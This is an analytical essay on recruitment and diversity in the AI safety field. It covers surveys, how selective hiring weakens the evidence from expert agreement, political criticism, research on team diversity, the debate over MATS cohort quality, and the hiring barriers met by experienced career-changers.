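A survey by Berg and colleagues could help to explain this. It asked researchers what they believed and what they thought other researchers believed. In early 2024, most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years but thought their colleagues did. They also thought their colleagues saw safety research and capabilities research as incompatible, though most did not. They overestimated by about two and a half times how many colleagues thought intelligence mattered most for having an impact, and underestimated how much colleagues valued hard work and getting on with people.

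A newcomer who misjudges the consensus in this way may keep quiet about a view that most colleagues hold. If so, hiring people with different opinions won't help much unless they also say what they think. An annual anonymous staff poll would take very little time or money and would show people where they had misread each other.

Berg and colleagues also report that men and women differed on basic questions, including whether alignment research requires an engineering background. Men outnumbered women nine to one in the survey, which included only about a dozen women, so this finding should be checked with a larger sample. If it held up, it would be the most direct evidence that who works in the field affects which ideas the field holds.

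### Agreement among people chosen for agreeing

If a safety organisation turns down people who don't think AI is dangerous, its staff's agreement that AI is dangerous is weaker evidence for that view, even if they have studied the question for years.

Suppose an argument about AI risk convinces 60% of the people who study it if it is sound, and 20% if it isn't. Each convinced person picked at random from those who have studied it is then evidence in its favour, with a strength of

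P(convinced if sound) / P(convinced if unsound) = 0.6 / 0.2 = 3

If ten such people were all convinced, the odds that the argument is sound would rise by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000. But if an organisation hires only people who are convinced, all ten of its researchers will be convinced whether or not the argument is sound, so the ratio is 1 and their agreement provides no evidence.

Real organisations are less strict. Suppose this one hires unconvinced applicants at a tenth of the rate of convinced ones. About 94% of its staff will be convinced if the argument is sound and 71% if it isn't, so each convinced employee has a strength of only 1.3. Ten of them would raise the odds about 15-fold, far less than 59,000-fold.

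Doubters become more informative under the same conditions. A doubter picked at random from everyone who had studied the argument would halve the odds that it is sound, while one on this organisation's staff would cut them by a factor of more than four, because the organisation would employ so few doubters if the argument were sound. Outsiders should therefore pay close attention when people in AI safety reject part of the standard story, as two of the 17 experts did with AI takeover. Similarly, when a company hires people who expect AI to go well, its staff's optimism is weak evidence about the risk, and their resignations in protest are stronger evidence.

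All this assumes that people judge the argument separately. In practice many of them read the same essays and learned from the same mentors, so their errors overlap. If the errors in n people's forecasts have an average correlation of r, the average of those forecasts is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r at 0.3, 17 forecasters are worth about three, and a thousand are worth hardly any more. Hiring more people with the same training therefore does little to improve a forecast, while hiring a few whose mistakes are different can help a lot. (Epoch AI's mixture of worried and sceptical staff had this advantage, whatever else went wrong.)

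Unanimity in a safety organisation is worse evidence about the risk from AI than the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, who were not hired for worrying about extinction. This doesn't mean the field is mistaken. Every specialism attracts people who think its subject matters, and someone who has studied an argument for years may understand it better than a random critic. Introductory courses could provide better evidence still by asking all their students for a view of the risk before and after the course, and following up those who dropped out. This would help show how many people study the arguments carefully and remain unconvinced.

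### Political standing

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was using the Horizon fellowship to pay for staff who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics quoted in the article said that this network drew attention away from AI's present harms and towards rules that might suit the leading AI companies. Placements funded by outside groups were common in Washington and the fellows' funding was no secret, but the story was damaging because so many AI policy placements seemed tied to one donor, one movement and one view of AI.

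Politicians have since made similar charges. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would favour it. In February 2026, during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of hiding behind the rhetoric of effective altruism. By then some officials were using the movement's name as an insult, and a safety organisation full of its members was easy to attack.

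Richard Ngo, one of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety*, thought the field had caused some of this itself. He objected that it tried to raise large sums, gain influence in companies and governments, keep information secret, and favour people who shared its concern when awarding jobs and grants. Each of these may be reasonable, but he argued that together they look like a bid for power, and that outsiders cannot tell whether the stated motives are the real ones.

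A more varied staff would not have prevented most of these attacks, which were largely about money and motives. The money would still have come from a few donors, and an administration that opposes regulation would have found other criticisms. The shortage of conservatives is a more practical handicap, because an organisation that wants to send someone to a Republican office will struggle to find a person whom the office regards as an ally.

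There is evidence that the field can overcome this handicap. In 2025 Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene, child-safety campaigners and the advocacy group Encode opposed Senator Ted Cruz's plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and the plan failed. *AI safety undervalues founders* cites this as a sign that the field has unlikely allies. People could want the same outcome as a safety organisation without working there or sharing its theory of how AI might end the world.

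Nobody seems to have measured how much the field's reputation harms it. Researchers could do so inexpensively by sending legislators' staff the same policy memo under the names of different organisations, some known for ties to effective altruism and some not, and asking how much they trust it.

### What research on diverse teams supports

People who want a broader workforce often cite Hong and Page's 2004 theorem, which is usually, and misleadingly, summed up as "diversity trumps ability".

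In the model, people look for the best of many possible solutions. Each person starts from some solution and improves it with their own method until that method gets stuck. In a team, each member continues from the solution where another got stuck. Hong and Page assume that no single method always finds the best solution, and that whenever a search gets stuck on a worse one, at least one method in the population can improve on it. They then compare a team picked at random from a very large population with a team of that population's best individual performers.

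In a large enough group, the best performers all use the same method, the best one, so a team of them gets stuck wherever any one of them would. A randomly chosen team, if it is also large enough, contains every method, so someone on it can always make progress until the team reaches the best solution.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson pointed out that this conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions. The theorem compares a team of clones with a team certain to include whoever is needed. It does not show that a random group would beat a group of very able people who differ somewhat, which is the choice employers face. It also doesn't apply to differences in sex, race or nationality, unless these go with different ways of solving problems.

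In Hong and Page's model, team members also all recognise a better solution as soon as one of them finds it. AI safety researchers often can't tell whether a new idea is better than the old one, and a varied team without a good test may go on disagreeing. Variety should therefore help most where results are easy to check, such as in finding ways round an AI model's safeguards, where researchers can see that an attack has worked without settling a philosophical argument.

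Studies of real teams find a weak link between diversity and performance. Wallrich and colleagues combined 615 reports in a 2024 meta-analysis, *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance*. Diversity of demographics, professional background and thinking each correlated positively with performance on average, but the correlations were below 0.1, which means each accounts for less than 1% of the variation in performance between teams. The relationship was somewhat stronger for complex tasks, which is mildly encouraging for research organisations.

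The evidence doesn't support an employer's promise that hiring more women or more lawyers will produce better safety research. It also doesn't support the fear that mixed teams do worse. Recruiting more widely through an open search is fairer to candidates and reaches more able people, whether or not mixed teams perform better.

### The case for a narrow pool

New hires who already know why researchers worry about deceptive models can start work immediately, while others need time to catch up. The person best placed to help them is usually a senior researcher with little time to spare.

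How much time this saves depends on the job. Leaders of safety organisations interviewed in early 2026 disagreed about research managers. One thought that even a strong project manager would struggle without knowing the research. Another thought that newcomers could learn the context in weeks, while the judgement that comes with seniority takes years. To deal with outside institutions, one organisation hired an experienced professional with no background in AI safety. The interviewee said that this person learned enough within weeks and made the organisation far more efficient. This is only one case, but it suggests that employers ask for too much when they insist on years in the community for this kind of job.

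The stronger argument for recruiting narrowly is that growth could dilute the field, lowering its members' average judgement or commitment. An influential 2022 memo made this argument against building a mass movement. MATS took the worry seriously at the time. *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* says that MATS had expected wider advertising to lower the average quality of applicants somewhat, but had not yet seen a huge influx. MATS was also advertising more to student groups that already focused on AI safety. In the winter of 2022–23 it had hired staff to help fellows with research strategy. These staff were separate from the people who evaluated fellows, so that fellows could admit to problems they would hide from a mentor.

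Ryan Kidd has since become more dismissive of this concern. In *AI safety undervalues founders* he says he doesn't really understand it, because later stages can keep their standards high even if many weak candidates enter at the early ones. Forums can moderate posts more strictly, and funders can cut grants as a last resort. He also argues that a lower average doesn't have to matter. Suppose 1,000 people each produce ten units of useful work, and another 1,000 join who produce six each. The average falls to eight, but the total rises from 10,000 to 16,000. Growth makes the field worse off only if the newcomers take up enough of other people's time, or do enough harm, to cancel out more than 6,000 units.

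Oliver Habryka argues that rejected applicants learn to show selectors what they want to see, and that those who have built their identity around belonging to the field may try to change its standards. He thinks this makes it harder for selectors to tell good candidates from bad, and compares it to the pressure on elite universities to lower their entry requirements and give better grades. Kidd replied that he had not felt much pressure from rejected applicants, and that such pressure had not destroyed universities.

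As a fellowship becomes more popular, the share of suitable people among those it selects can fall unless it improves its tests, even if nobody cheats. Suppose its tests pass 90% of suitable applicants and 10% of unsuitable ones. If 200 people apply and half are suitable, 90 suitable and 10 unsuitable people pass. If the fellowship becomes famous and 2,000 people apply, 200 of them suitable, the same tests pass 180 of each. The pass rate has fallen from 50% to 18%, which looks like a rise in standards, but the share of suitable people among those who pass has fallen from 90% to 50%.

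### Habryka and Kidd on the MATS cohorts

In November 2025 Habryka wrote, in the discussion of Kidd's post, that the quality of the median MATS participant had obviously gone down for several cohorts. He said that half the participants couldn't really explain, by the end of the programme, why AI might be an existential risk. He added that they might be better machine-learning researchers than the early fellows, but they were worse contributors to the field.

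Kidd answered that the standard had risen with every programme for four years. He cited the falling acceptance rate, scores on coding tests, the jobs fellows went on to get, and their mentors' ratings. Mentors faced more competition too, as MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but 27% for winter 2026. He called the claim about half the fellows incorrect, and thought Habryka was noticing a shift from theory to experiments. Connectors, who create new research directions, now tended to make up a smaller share of each cohort, but he believed their number had generally grown with the programme.

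Habryka pointed out that his theory predicts a falling acceptance rate, and the example of the 2,000 applicants shows why such a fall proves little. The coding scores don't help much either, because among people who got in, those with higher scores did not tend to get better ratings. The remaining evidence is the ratings themselves, and MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives their averages, out of ten.

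| Cohort | Fellows rated | Average rating | Rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 95 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 76 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 106 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2026 | 93 | 7.52 | 40% |

These figures support neither man very well. They don't show the steady decline that Habryka described. Kidd said that the ratings had consistently increased, but the last cohort in the table had not finished when he wrote, and the ratings of the three before it rose slightly and then fell. He may have been thinking of earlier cohorts, which the analysis leaves out. Although the latest average is the highest, MATS sees no clear jump in quality.

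Habryka asked whether anyone had broken the ratings down by mentor. He guessed that MATS had recruited more mentors who mainly wanted machine-learning skill, and had got better at finding people who had it. The ratings would then rise even if fellows understood less about the risks. The published table doesn't show ratings by mentor, so it can't rule this out.

The rating form has separate marks for knowledge of AI safety and for research skill, but they mostly rise and fall together. MATS also found a second, weaker pattern in the marks, which accounts for 21% to 23% of the variation in every cohort. This could be the difference between skill and understanding or something else, and MATS could find out which from data it already has.

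Other measures are no better so far. Recent fellows have published less, but they have had less time to publish. Reviewers score fellows' research plans, but MATS found that these scores agree only weakly with mentors' ratings, and that the agreement has weakened with each cohort.

Habryka's most striking claim would be easy to test. Someone trusted by both sides could pick 30 fellows at random near the end of a programme and ask each to explain how AI might cause a catastrophe and what the best objection is. If half of fellows couldn't do it, a sample of 30 would almost certainly have a failure rate between 30% and 70%, far from the few per cent that Kidd would presumably expect. To measure change over time, judges could read final projects from early and recent cohorts without knowing which were which. A few mentors who have taught in many cohorts could also compare their fellows across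 cohorts.

No test would settle what the field needs. Kidd thinks it is good that the average fellow now spends more time on experiments and less on reading about strategy. MATS has tried strategy workshops and reading groups, but few fellows engaged with them. Another reader complained that MATS had dropped almost all the mentors who worked on the real technical problems in favour of mentors who worked on easier ones. Habryka sees a decline in the cohort, but someone who thinks the field mainly needs more experiments will see an improvement.

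### What experienced newcomers met

Several people in the field now think it should look for older recruits. One respondent quoted in the discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* argued that attracting experienced people, who could lead organisations and bring in others from their networks, was much more important than training more juniors. They thought that most fellowships acted as internship programmes for the AI companies.

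Experienced professionals have started to move into AI safety, and many have found it hard to get in. In 2026 interviewers spoke to 18 professionals who were trying to enter the field from technology, government, law, consulting, health care and other areas, and to seven people who led organisations or worked on recruitment. The 18 had an average of 15 years' experience, and some had more than 30. Thirteen people called the move the most complicated career change they had made. Most had come forward after reading an article about the shortage of generalists, so people with a grievance may be over-represented. The interviewers also did not separate those who had succeeded from those who were still trying.

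One senior professional applied for a job managing a small team and went through eight stages over eight months, including eight hours of work tests and a work trial. Another completed weeks of tests, then met a final interviewer who didn't know what they had submitted. A product specialist with ten years' experience was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what sort of project would count. One experienced public-health worker reported hearing from several people in AI safety that former government employees are too rigid and bound by rules, although much public-health work consists of making decisions about new dangers with little information.

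Employers also found it hard to choose between applicants. One received 670 applications for a single job, and another said that at least 20 candidates in each round seemed ready to go further. One organisation found that candidates with strong records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, while somebody with a less obvious background did very well by setting priorities and thinking independently. These accounts suggest that employers are right to test experienced applicants but can't yet tell from a CV which ones to test.

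Employers and candidates recognise different signs of quality, which is part of the problem. Five people on the hiring side described questions about values that depended on knowing the community, such as which events a candidate had attended or programmes they had joined. Three organisations said they found it hard to judge credentials from elsewhere. Nine candidates did not know which of their achievements mattered, and one had tried describing the same career differently depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about commitment or competence. An employer who uses familiarity with the community to measure concern about AI will reject people who care a great deal but learned about the subject recently.

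Rejected candidates seldom found out what had gone wrong. Seven of those interviewed wanted better feedback, because they couldn't tell whether they lacked a skill, had described it badly or had applied at the wrong time. Candidates also hold back criticism of organisations. One said it was risky to criticise an organisation's hiring when they might later need a reference from it.

At least three of the 18 were supporting families when they left secure, well-paid jobs to make the change. Three had won a grant or a paid fellowship. Seven said they had reached a point where they could not keep going. Five had started their own projects, such as consultancies, and three more were considering it. The field may gain from some of these projects, but a 50-year-old manager who founds a one-person consultancy because nobody would hire them is not doing the job that growing organisations say they can't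 fill.

One interviewee suggested copying the Presidential Management Fellowship, which the American government used to run for graduates of any subject. A single national assessment tested whether candidates could write, analyse a problem, recommend a solution and work with others. Those who passed could apply to any federal agency and had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. AI safety has no central employer to run such a scheme, so one would work only if many organisations agreed beforehand to consider everyone who passed, including people they had never heard of.
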